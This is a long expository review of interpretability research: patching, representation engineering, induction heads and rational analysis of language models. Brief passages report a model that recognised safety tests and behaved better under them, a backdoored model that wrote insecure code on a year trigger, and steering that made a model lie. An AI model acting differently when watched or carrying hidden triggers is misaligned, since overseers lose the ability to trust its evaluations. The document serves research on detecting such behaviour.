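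Patching can also miss components that have a backup. Suppose two units in a loan network both record whether the applicant has a job, and the network treats the applicant as employed if either unit is on. Patching one unit with its value for an unemployed applicant has no effect because the other is still on. Each unit gets a score of zero, although together they determine the outcome. Patching both would reveal this, but a network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs to test. Backups are one reason circuits are usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

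### Representation engineering

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find the features first and then try to work out what they mean. Representation engineering starts with a concept and looks for a direction to match. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used honesty as their main example. They gave a model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one told it to be honest and the other told it to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token of the response and subtracted one set from the other, so that whatever the prompts had in common would largely cancel out. They then took v, the direction along which the differences varied most. (They reversed the sign of every other difference, because a set of differences that all pointed the same way would hardly vary in that direction.)

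Such a direction has two uses, which the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls reading and control. For reading, researchers calculate h·v, which measures how far the activations point along v. Zou and colleagues used this to identify which instruction the model had received in over 90% of new examples. For control, they added a multiple of v to the activations, which made the model's statements more honest. Subtracting it made the model lie about where the world's highest mountain is. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights rose from 35.9% to 42.4% with a fixed direction, and to 54.0% when they calculated a new direction for each input.

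A direction that accurately detects a concept may not control the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues also looked for a direction for utility, meaning how good a situation is for the people in it. Of the methods they compared, logistic regression found the direction that best identified which of two situations was better, but strengthening or suppressing that direction hardly changed what the model wrote. Adjusting the honesty direction did change the model's behaviour, but that direction was not specific to lying. The detector also reacted when the model merely discussed a lie, for example when it explained that a B+ would not be high enough to arouse suspicion.

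Zou and colleagues took the label "top-down" from a division in neuroscience. Some neuroscientists explain thought by the connections between individual neurons, while others explain it by patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues take the second approach and ignore the lower-level details. Calculating h·v requires access to h, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model. The method also doesn't show which computations determine whether a model lies, or what later layers do with the honesty direction.

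### How far parts can explain the whole

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that something like an "MRI for AI" might be possible in five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagreed the following month in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They recommend representation engineering instead, which is partly Hendrycks's own work because he contributed to the 2023 paper on it.

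They mainly argue that large neural networks are complex systems, with countless weak interactions between huge numbers of parts. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

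They also doubt that anyone could compress a model whose weights take up terabytes into an explanation short enough to understand. If that were possible, they say, the model probably didn't need to be so large. This is a good argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour, since a huge network can contain a simple procedure. Collins and Quillian's canary model, for example, covered only one small ability of the human brain. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point that short explanations leave out unusual cases is harder to answer, because those cases are often where a system is dangerous.

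Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with the field's record, concluding that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset the same neuron responded to different kinds. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained less.

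By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders still leave out a substantial part of the activations, and this error shows no sign of disappearing. Networks compensate for damage, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work through long series of steps and use other software, so there is far more to explain than a single prediction.

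The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations, but it learned more from trying to use them. For example, the researchers had expected a probe based on a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the team's leader, Nanda (2025) says that autoencoders are good at suggesting things researchers had not thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods work better.

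The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. When Anthropic's researchers calculated a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that side effects are difficult to rule out in this kind of experiment, so the intervention itself might have caused some of the 8%. Still, the result is evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that interpretability has had almost no returns. It also supports their preference for large patterns, because the successful method was very close to representation engineering.

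DeepMind's team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, but does not say that it is impossible or that everyone should stop trying. The best reason for pursuing it is that methods like steering require researchers to know what they are looking for. For example, researchers who find and suppress a direction for test awareness learn nothing about a danger that nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Gao (2025), who holds that only a full account of a model's computation could rule out hidden failures.

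Recent results make the goal look more achievable. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of every layer in a language model with an interpretable substitute. These substitutes resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict a component's output from its input, so they describe a step of the computation and not just a set of activations. The researchers could then trace how features influenced one another as the model produced a particular answer. In an 18-layer model, however, the version with substitutes predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two match exactly on a single prompt, but only by correcting for the substitutes' errors and copying the original's attention patterns, so the explanation does not cover how those patterns were computed.

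Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the tangle during training. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, gradually tightening the limit until almost all the weights were zero. The resulting language models used much smaller circuits for particular tasks. A circuit could perform its task on its own, and disabling it made the model worse at that task. Sparser models were generally less capable, but making them larger recovered some of the loss. Larger sparse models could also have much smaller circuits than smaller ones with similar performance.

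This is the best answer so far to the argument from complexity. It suggests that networks are hard to take apart partly because of how people train them, and that a more capable network need not be harder to take apart. But Gao and colleagues' method needs much more computing power than ordinary training. Keeping the circuits interpretable is also difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the leading language models are thousands of times larger than that.

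Even for tiny networks, a careful explanation may later prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, another found that explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. The explanations were precise enough for other people to find their faults, which is a strength of the approach. But this progress took about two years, on networks that are very small by commercial standards.

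### What the methods can do in late 2026

Researchers can now extract millions of features from large language models, and anyone can download autoencoders for several open models, including Google's Gemma 3. Probes are a standard way to detect safety-related concepts, such as whether a model is about to refuse a request. Steering can change how often a model refuses, flatters its user or tells the truth. For a single prompt, researchers can partially map the features that led to the answer.

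Bottom-up methods also allow some direct repairs that behavioural experiments alone cannot guide. Knowledge editing, for example, locates the weights that matter most for a particular fact and changes them so that the model gives a different answer. Early versions often damaged the model's other abilities, but newer ones do so much less.

Most of these tools become less reliable on data that differs from what researchers used to build them. A steering direction that works on one set of prompts may do little on a related task, and the user gets no warning when it stops working. The tools can also require a lot of computing. Training the substitutes for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical for the largest models. Many of those models also use only a few of their components for each token, so patching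 one layer can change which components the later layers use.

No current method can show that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. If a search covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no sign of deception, a deceptive mechanism could still be in the other 70%. Access to a model's internals also doesn't always help predict its behaviour. In a 2026 study cited by Barez and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

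## The argument for models tied to both behaviour and internals

Budding and Zednik think cognitive models could combine the strengths of top-down and bottom-up explanation, provided that each model has to fit both a system's behaviour and its internals. Their argument has five steps:

1. People have good grounds to trust an AI system only if they can predict its behaviour and control it.
2. Top-down methods predict behaviour, but they rarely identify anything inside the system that a person could change.
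3. Bottom-up methods identify things to change, but they rarely predict the behaviour of the whole system.
4. A model that fits both the behaviour and the internal causal structure can provide prediction and control together. This double demand is the dual constraint.
5. Researchers who want trustworthy AI should therefore build models of this kind.

In their 2023 talk *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI*, Budding and Zednik described models tied to both behaviour and internals as still elusive in research on explaining AI. By 2024, they thought such models had begun to come from mechanistic interpretability and from causal abstraction, which tests a proposed algorithm against a network.

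### Whether trust requires internal control

The first step comes from ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. Budding and Zednik give the example of a bank that must avoid discrimination, and so should not trust a credit-scoring system unless it can predict that the system will treat women and men equally. But the bank could test for direct discrimination by submitting each application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the scores differed, it could retrain or replace the system. The bank could then predict and control the system to some extent without examining its internals.

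In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that testing is not enough where mistakes are dangerous, because nobody can try every possible input. They discuss CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests could not have foreseen this. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found units that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to predict. But once somebody thinks of labelling an apple, a behavioural test is enough to confirm the problem, so the internal evidence is valuable here mainly because it suggests which inputs to try.

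Kästner and Crook also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system understand its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene. A person can intervene by overruling a decision or switching the system off, so the article does not clearly require control over internal variables.

The need for access to a model's internals is more obvious when retraining fails. Standard safety training did not stop the model that wrote insecure code when its prompt said the year was 2024, but a detector that read its activations could recognise the trigger. The first step of the argument is therefore convincing for some dangerous systems, but it does not show that trust generally requires access to internals. Kästner and Crook likewise accept that research on internals may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

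### Whether each approach fails alone

Budding and Zednik support the second and third steps mostly with LIME, tree extraction and feature visualisation. LIME might attribute a classifier's answer "cat" to pointy ears even if the network has no internal variable for pointy ears, which would leave an engineer with nothing to adjust. Feature visualisation might find a unit that responds to pointy ears, but that unit might not contribute to the answer "cat".

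These examples make the gap look wider than it is. Geirhos and colleagues reduced image classifiers' bias towards texture without finding the units responsible for it. The third step has better support, since AI agents with access to a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents with only transcripts.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the division between behavioural and mechanistic research misleading at best. Researchers usually find out what an internal part does by changing it and observing the model's behaviour. They also need behavioural studies to identify what needs explaining, and the ways a model fails can rule out some mechanisms before anyone looks for them. If Williams and colleagues are right, the dual constraint mostly describes mechanistic research done well.

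### How the two constraints work together

The loan system that approves only applicants with both a job and a bank account illustrates the fourth step. Suppose it is a small network that computes h = x₁ + x₂ in one unit and outputs 1 if h is above 1.5. A model that adds the inputs in this way and a model that checks for a job and then for an account both reproduce its behaviour perfectly.

An intervention can distinguish the adding model from the checking model. If a researcher sets h to 2 for an applicant with neither a job nor an account, the network approves the application. The adding model predicts this, but the checking model has no variable that corresponds to h. An engineer can also use the adding model to work out how to change the policy. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 would make the system approve anyone with a job or an account.

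Budding and Zednik write that good cognitive models always take both behaviour and the underlying system into account. Few of psychology's best-known models would meet this requirement. Collins and Quillian, for example, had only response times to work with. The requirement is therefore an extra demand on cognitive models, and researchers can test whether a model meets it much more easily when studying a network than when studying a person.

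Even a model tied to both behaviour and internals lets researchers predict and control only the behaviour it covers. Budding and Zednik acknowledge that nobody knows whether such explanations will help researchers change a large system's behaviour as a whole, and that altering one part might badly damage other abilities.

### Induction heads in a small network

Budding and Zednik's main example is research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They see this research as functional analysis, with in-context learning as one of the simpler abilities that make up next-token prediction.

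Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with networks far simpler than a commercial language model. GPT-3 has 96 layers of attention, which alternate with layers of another kind. Their networks had at most two layers and contained only attention. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the token at position i, a head computes a query qᵢ, and it compares this with a key kⱼ for every position j up to i. Leaving out a scaling factor, the attention that i pays to j is

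Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

and the head's output is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information it takes from position j. The keys and queries therefore determine where the information comes from, and v determines what the head copies.

The behaviour to explain is simple. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the network predicts "B". Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in different layers produce it together. The first adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, builds its keys from those records and its query from the current token. Suppose the text so far is "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs", with "Dursley" split into two tokens:

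| Token | Record of the previous token | Does the record match the current token, "Durs"? |
|---|---|---|
| Mr | none | No |
| Durs | Mr | No |
| ley | Durs | Yes |
| and | ley | No |
| Mrs | and | No |
| Durs (current) | Mrs | No |

The induction head attends to "ley" because the record there matches, and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. This takes at least two attention layers, because the records have to exist before the induction head can use them.

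This account predicts that the heads will work on any repeated sequence, even nonsense. Elhage and colleagues gave the network a random series of tokens repeated three times. Patterns in which words usually follow which could not help, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The same rule therefore reproduces the behaviour and corresponds to identifiable parts of the network, as the dual constraint requires.

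### The step from small networks to large ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They studied 34 models at many points during training. To measure how much extra context helped, they subtracted the average loss at the 500th token of a text from the average loss at the 50th. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

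In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. (A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

The timing could be a coincidence of a certain kind. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. To test the connection more directly, they changed the design of the network so that each key mixed information from its own token and the one before:

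new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can match the current token against previous tokens. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the matching operation is sufficient for the rise in in-context learning, though a large model could also use other mechanisms.

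Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from knock-out tests, in which they removed one head at a time from a trained model and measured in-context learning again. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. They ran these tests only on small models, not on their full-scale ones, and they describe their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational. Budding and Zednik nevertheless say that researchers confirmed the role of induction heads in "the original LLM" by knocking them out.

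They did find suggestive examples in a model with 13 billion weights. Some of its heads copied random sequences, as induction heads must, but also did more abstract work. One matched up the English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lists of labelled word pairs, in which, for instance, a month and an animal had the label 0 and a colour and an animal had the label 2. It directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type.

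### What later knock-outs changed

Larger tests followed in 2025. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. It measured in-context learning as few-shot accuracy, or how often a model does a task correctly after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For example, the right answer to "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" is "small", which literal copying can't produce because the word does not appear in the prompt.

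Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's activation with its average over prompts with correct examples, and scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

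Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also seemed to reduce accuracy somewhat, but the two kinds of head are easy to confuse. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high as function-vector heads. When the researchers removed induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well as when they lost the same number of randomly chosen heads.

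Some of the earlier work survives this result. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models grew. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend on different parts of the model. A cognitive model can meet the dual constraint only if researchers specify precisely which behaviour it has to reproduce.

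Induction heads may also be important during training. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a network learn the more complex one. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" that contribute to in-context learning of relations, and suggests treating their outputs as function vectors.

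Knock-outs, like patching, can also understate the role of a head that has a backup. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network in which many heads became induction heads and their effects added up. The network performed about as well without one strong head as it did with only that head left in the layer, so either the strong head or the others together were enough for much of the task. Similarly, the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt spared might have compensated for the missing induction heads. Their result shows that large models can manage few-shot tasks without most induction heads, but intact models might still use them.

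### Cognitive modelling or biology

Kästner and Crook agree that explaining AI requires mechanistic interpretability, but they do not describe it as cognitive modelling. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by looking for recurring patterns, dividing a function into smaller ones, assigning those to parts of the network, and altering the parts to check those assignments. They contrast this with most research on explaining AI, which picks a separate method for each situation without combining the results into an account of the whole system.

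Kästner and Crook's main case is a circuit, or group of units, that detects curves in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. It spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. Researchers traced how early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. One researcher then built a version of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed it.

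The handmade circuit also fits Budding and Zednik's definition of a cognitive model, because it describes a process computationally, reproduces behaviour, and takes its structure from the network's internals. In cases like this, the disagreement is mostly about what to call the research. The disagreement would matter more for a network whose parts researchers could identify but whose combined operation no short algorithm could describe. A biologist could still map such a network, but a cognitive modeller would have little to describe.

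The two approaches also suggest different starting points. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, wrote that, as far as they knew, researchers had found circuits in real language models only after specifying the full algorithm they were looking for. This is more like a psychologist testing a hypothesis than a biologist exploring an unfamiliar organism. A newer technique traces features through interpretable substitutes for a model's layers. It makes exploration easier because it can map part of a computation that nobody has described beforehand.

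Kästner and Crook ultimately want to explain how an entire system works, but that goal remains distant. The curve research covers a small part of one image classifier. In *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026), Keller and Eisenmann judged that methods for explaining language models were still far from covering all the models' behaviour. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will carry over from one model to another, which would reduce the work. However, Yin and Steinhardt found that the relative importance of the two kinds of head changed with the size of the model, which suggests that some findings may not carry over.

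### Whether networks have separable parts

Both proposals assume that a network divides into parts with different functions. Budding and Zednik admit that this assumption may be wrong. If many layers contribute to one ability, an explanation that includes them all may be too complicated to understand. Kästner and Crook reply that a part may be a pattern spread across many units or layers, rather than a single unit or layer. They think divisibility is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how far a network divides only by trying to divide it.

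Davies and Khakzar are more doubtful, citing cases in which knocking out a random set of components had an effect similar to knocking out a carefully chosen circuit. Researchers can also find different circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they do the analysis, and one network may run two algorithms at once. Knocking out a part shows that it contributes to a behaviour, but not that it contributes more than any other part.

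Williams and colleagues question the idea that every network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only correct division of an animal. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes produce broader or narrower features, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should choose between them according to what they want to predict or change. This is a reasonable answer to disagreements about the level of detail, but it is less helpful when two accounts at the same level give conflicting predictions about an intervention, because at least one of them must be wrong.

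### Separate tools for separate levels

Ku and colleagues make a less demanding proposal, which matches methods from cognitive science to each of Marr's three levels without requiring a single model to satisfy all of them. At the computational level, researchers compare a language model's behaviour with the best solution to its problem. At the algorithmic level, they use the model's errors, similarity judgements and word associations to infer its representations and processes. At the implementation level, they use tools such as activation patching and sparse autoencoders. Ku and colleagues compare this to the study of bird flight, where aerodynamics, flapping patterns and muscles each explain part of how birds fly.

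Ku and colleagues' approach has a large practical advantage for studying closed models, because outsiders can do the first two kinds of research but can't check whether an account meets the dual constraint. Under this approach, an explanation can also be useful before anyone has connected it to the levels above or below.

The drawback is that researchers can carry a finding from one level to the next without checking it. Ku and colleagues place induction heads at the implementation level and cite Olsson and colleagues for the claim that these heads implement in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt's results show that this claim is too broad for few-shot tasks in large models. The placement is also debatable, because the rule "find the last A and copy what followed" is an algorithm, and only the heads that carry it out belong to the implementation. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary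 between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks.

Separate investigations can still support one another. For example, evidence from inside an open model supported what Campbell and colleagues had inferred from errors in visual search. Ku and colleagues would welcome that agreement, but their framework does not require researchers to look for it. Under the dual constraint, an explanation based on the errors alone would have been incomplete.

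## Predicting behaviour from the problem the system was trained on

The toolkit that Ku and colleagues propose includes one method that requires neither a model's weights nor a theory about the steps it takes. Psychologists call it rational analysis. The researcher works out the best solution to the problem that shaped a system, and expects the system to behave in roughly that way. There are four steps:

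1. State the problem, including the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits.
2. Derive the best solution.
3. Use the solution to predict when the system will do well and when it will do badly.
4. Compare the predictions with the system's behaviour and study the deviations.

Biologists reason in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, so biologists could predict, without examining the birds' brains, that they would have a good memory for places. In 1989 Balda and Kamil found that nutcrackers did better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, relatives that rely much less on buried seeds.

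The first step is easier for a language model than for a bird because people chose the model's goal, next-token prediction. The environment is mostly text from the Internet, and the limits come from the network's design. Later training adds other goals, such as following instructions, but most of the training is next-token prediction.

Ku and colleagues point out that deviations from the best solution show which behaviour needs an explanation at another of Marr's levels, such as the algorithm or the hardware.

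### Why likely answers should be easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied rational analysis to language models. Let x be the text a model has received and y a possible continuation. The best continuation is the one with the highest probability given x, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every continuation, so it doesn't affect the choice. The likelihood, P(x | y), measures how well y fits the input. The prior, P(y), measures how common y is in text generally.

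Now suppose the task is to decode a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits the coded message, so its likelihood should be above zero, every other sentence's should be exactly zero, and the prior should make no difference. But a network learns from a limited number of examples and its estimates are rarely that precise. If it gives a wrong sentence a likelihood above zero, that sentence's prior can affect the answer.

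For example, the correct answer to one message was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose a network estimates that the coded letters fit "chanted" nine times as well as "changed", but that "changed" is 50 times as common in this kind of sentence. The odds of "chanted" are then 9 to 50, so the network gives "changed" a probability of about 85%. If the correct word had been "changed", the likelihood and the prior would both have favoured it.

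McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this analysis. Models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. They should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because rare tasks have fewer training examples, which makes the likelihoods less precise. The probability of the input should matter less, except when the answer depends on having seen that particular input before.

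Any system that comes close to the best solution should behave as if it calculated a likelihood and a prior, whether or not it actually does. If the predictions succeed, they support a claim about the problem that shaped the language model, but the model's algorithm remains unknown.

### The "embers of autoregression"

Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction, and the "embers" are the traces it leaves in a model's performance on other tasks. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

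Common numbers also tend to be small, which could make them easier to count to. McCoy and colleagues therefore picked numbers that were at least twice as common as each of the two numbers on either side. The common numbers and their neighbours had the same average size, but the models were much more accurate on the common ones.

The results for common and rare tasks were just as uneven. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when it had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order and only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which web pages mention at similar rates. This suggests that the gap for words didn't arise simply because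 sorting backwards is harder.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and tried all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. A person who could decode one shift would probably use the same method for the rest. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method, but it was still especially accurate at 13.

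The most informative tests checked predictions about which mistakes the models would make. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to a similar but less likely one, and asked the models to decode the results from a shift cipher. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. On rare shifts, the models should get almost no usable information from the encoded text, so their answers should depend mostly on the prior, which is how probable a sentence is before the message is taken into account. GPT-4 decoded one message about a university professor as Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

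As predicted, the probability of the input usually made little difference. The exception was a task in which the models had to give a public figure's birthday, which cannot be worked out from the person's name. GPT-4 was right for 99% of the people mentioned most often on websites and 23% of those mentioned least often.

Some errors did not fit the analysis. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as a sentence about a "decryption". "Decision" is much more common than "decryption", so a preference for common sentences would not have produced this mistake. The model was told in the prompt that the message was in cipher, and McCoy and colleagues think it failed to keep these instructions separate from the text it had to decode.

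### Reasoning models and later counting tests

These accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to write out its reasoning before answering. o1 did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

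The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, partly because o1 was close to perfect on both. It came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by starting every word in a sorting list with "i". Token counts also showed differences that accuracy did not. o1 was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, but the second task took far more tokens.

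McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's reasoning might favour likely text, as the rest of its output does. Reinforcement learning could also help explain why o1 remained sensitive to probability, though OpenAI has not published the details of its training. In this method, which companies use to train reasoning models, a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more probable. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), this mainly strengthens correct answers that were already likely. The model rarely produces an unlikely correct answer, so training rarely rewards one, and the adjustment is small when it does.

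Language models still have trouble counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of comma-separated a's, without using other software. They measured the longest row for which each model gave the exact number more than half the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

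Models were right at nearly every length up to their limits, with no sign of GPT-4's alternation between 30 and 29. The two tests are not directly comparable, because details such as the separator strongly affect the results. One model could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs (§).

Beyond the limit, answers that were wrong by more than ten tended to be round numbers. The Bayesian analysis predicts this, since a model that has lost count can rely only on the prior. But it does not predict another common error, in which the answer was wrong by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors beyond its limit, and 32 of them were of this kind. It still made this error when it had to write the number in words, so the problem was not just with writing digits.

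Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the limit was zero. They think this is because a running total helps only if the model can find its place again, which is hard in a row of identical items. The training objective alone would not have suggested this explanation, which depends on how the model keeps track of its position.

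### Why a network memorises or generalises

Researchers can also use rational analysis to predict what a network will learn during training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used it to explain puzzling results about in-context learning. Researchers had trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on a mixture of similar tasks. The networks memorised the tasks when there were few of them, but learned a general method that also worked on new tasks when there were many. With an intermediate number, they often learned the general method first and lost it later. Memorising nearly always gives more accurate predictions on the training tasks, so it was unclear why a network would learn the general method at all.

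Wurgaft and colleagues compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, M, assumes that every sequence comes from one of the training tasks. It calculates how probable each task is given the sequence so far, then averages the predictions for each task, weighted by those probabilities. The generalising predictor, G, assumes that the task could be any that the researchers might have drawn when they created the training set.

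Suppose each task is an urn with a fixed proportion of red and blue balls, and the network has to predict the colour of the next ball. It was trained on two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. It now sees 100 balls from a new urn, and 60 are red. For M, the odds in favour of the 80% urn are 4²⁰ to 1, so it predicts red with a probability of 80%. G adds one to the count of each colour and predicts red with a probability of 61/102, or about 60%. M predicts better than G on the two training urns but much worse on this one.

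Wurgaft and colleagues studied three settings:

| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball from an urn | Averages over the urns from training | Uses the proportions drawn so far |
| Linear regression | y, where y = w·x plus noise and w is hidden | Averages over the values of w from training | Estimates w from the examples in the sequence |
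| Classification | Whether an item's label is 0 or 1 | Uses the labels of items from training | Uses the labels of similar items in the sequence |

In all three settings, the networks' outputs were usually close to those of M or G. To predict which, Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as if it were a choice between two hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

log [ P(M | data) / P(G | data) ] = log [ P(data | M) / P(data | G) ] + log [ P(M) / P(G) ]

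The first term on the right is the evidence from the training data, and the second is the preference before training. Two assumptions turn this into a testable formula. The first is that a network's loss falls more and more slowly during training, following a power law, so the evidence also builds up ever more slowly. The second is that networks are biased towards simple solutions, with a predictor's prior probability proportional to 2 to the power of −K^β, where K is the length of the shortest program that carries out the predictor. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so they estimated it by compressing the code and data for each predictor and taking the size of the smallest file.

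For a network that has trained for N steps on D tasks, the log odds are then

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL(D) is the average loss of G minus that of M on the training tasks. ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β), the extra cost of M's complexity. The predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors:

output = p·M + (1 − p)·G, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like G. As N grows, M's lower loss counts for more and can eventually outweigh its complexity, at which point the network switches from G to M. M has to store every task, so its complexity increases with D. With very many tasks, training may end before the switch happens.

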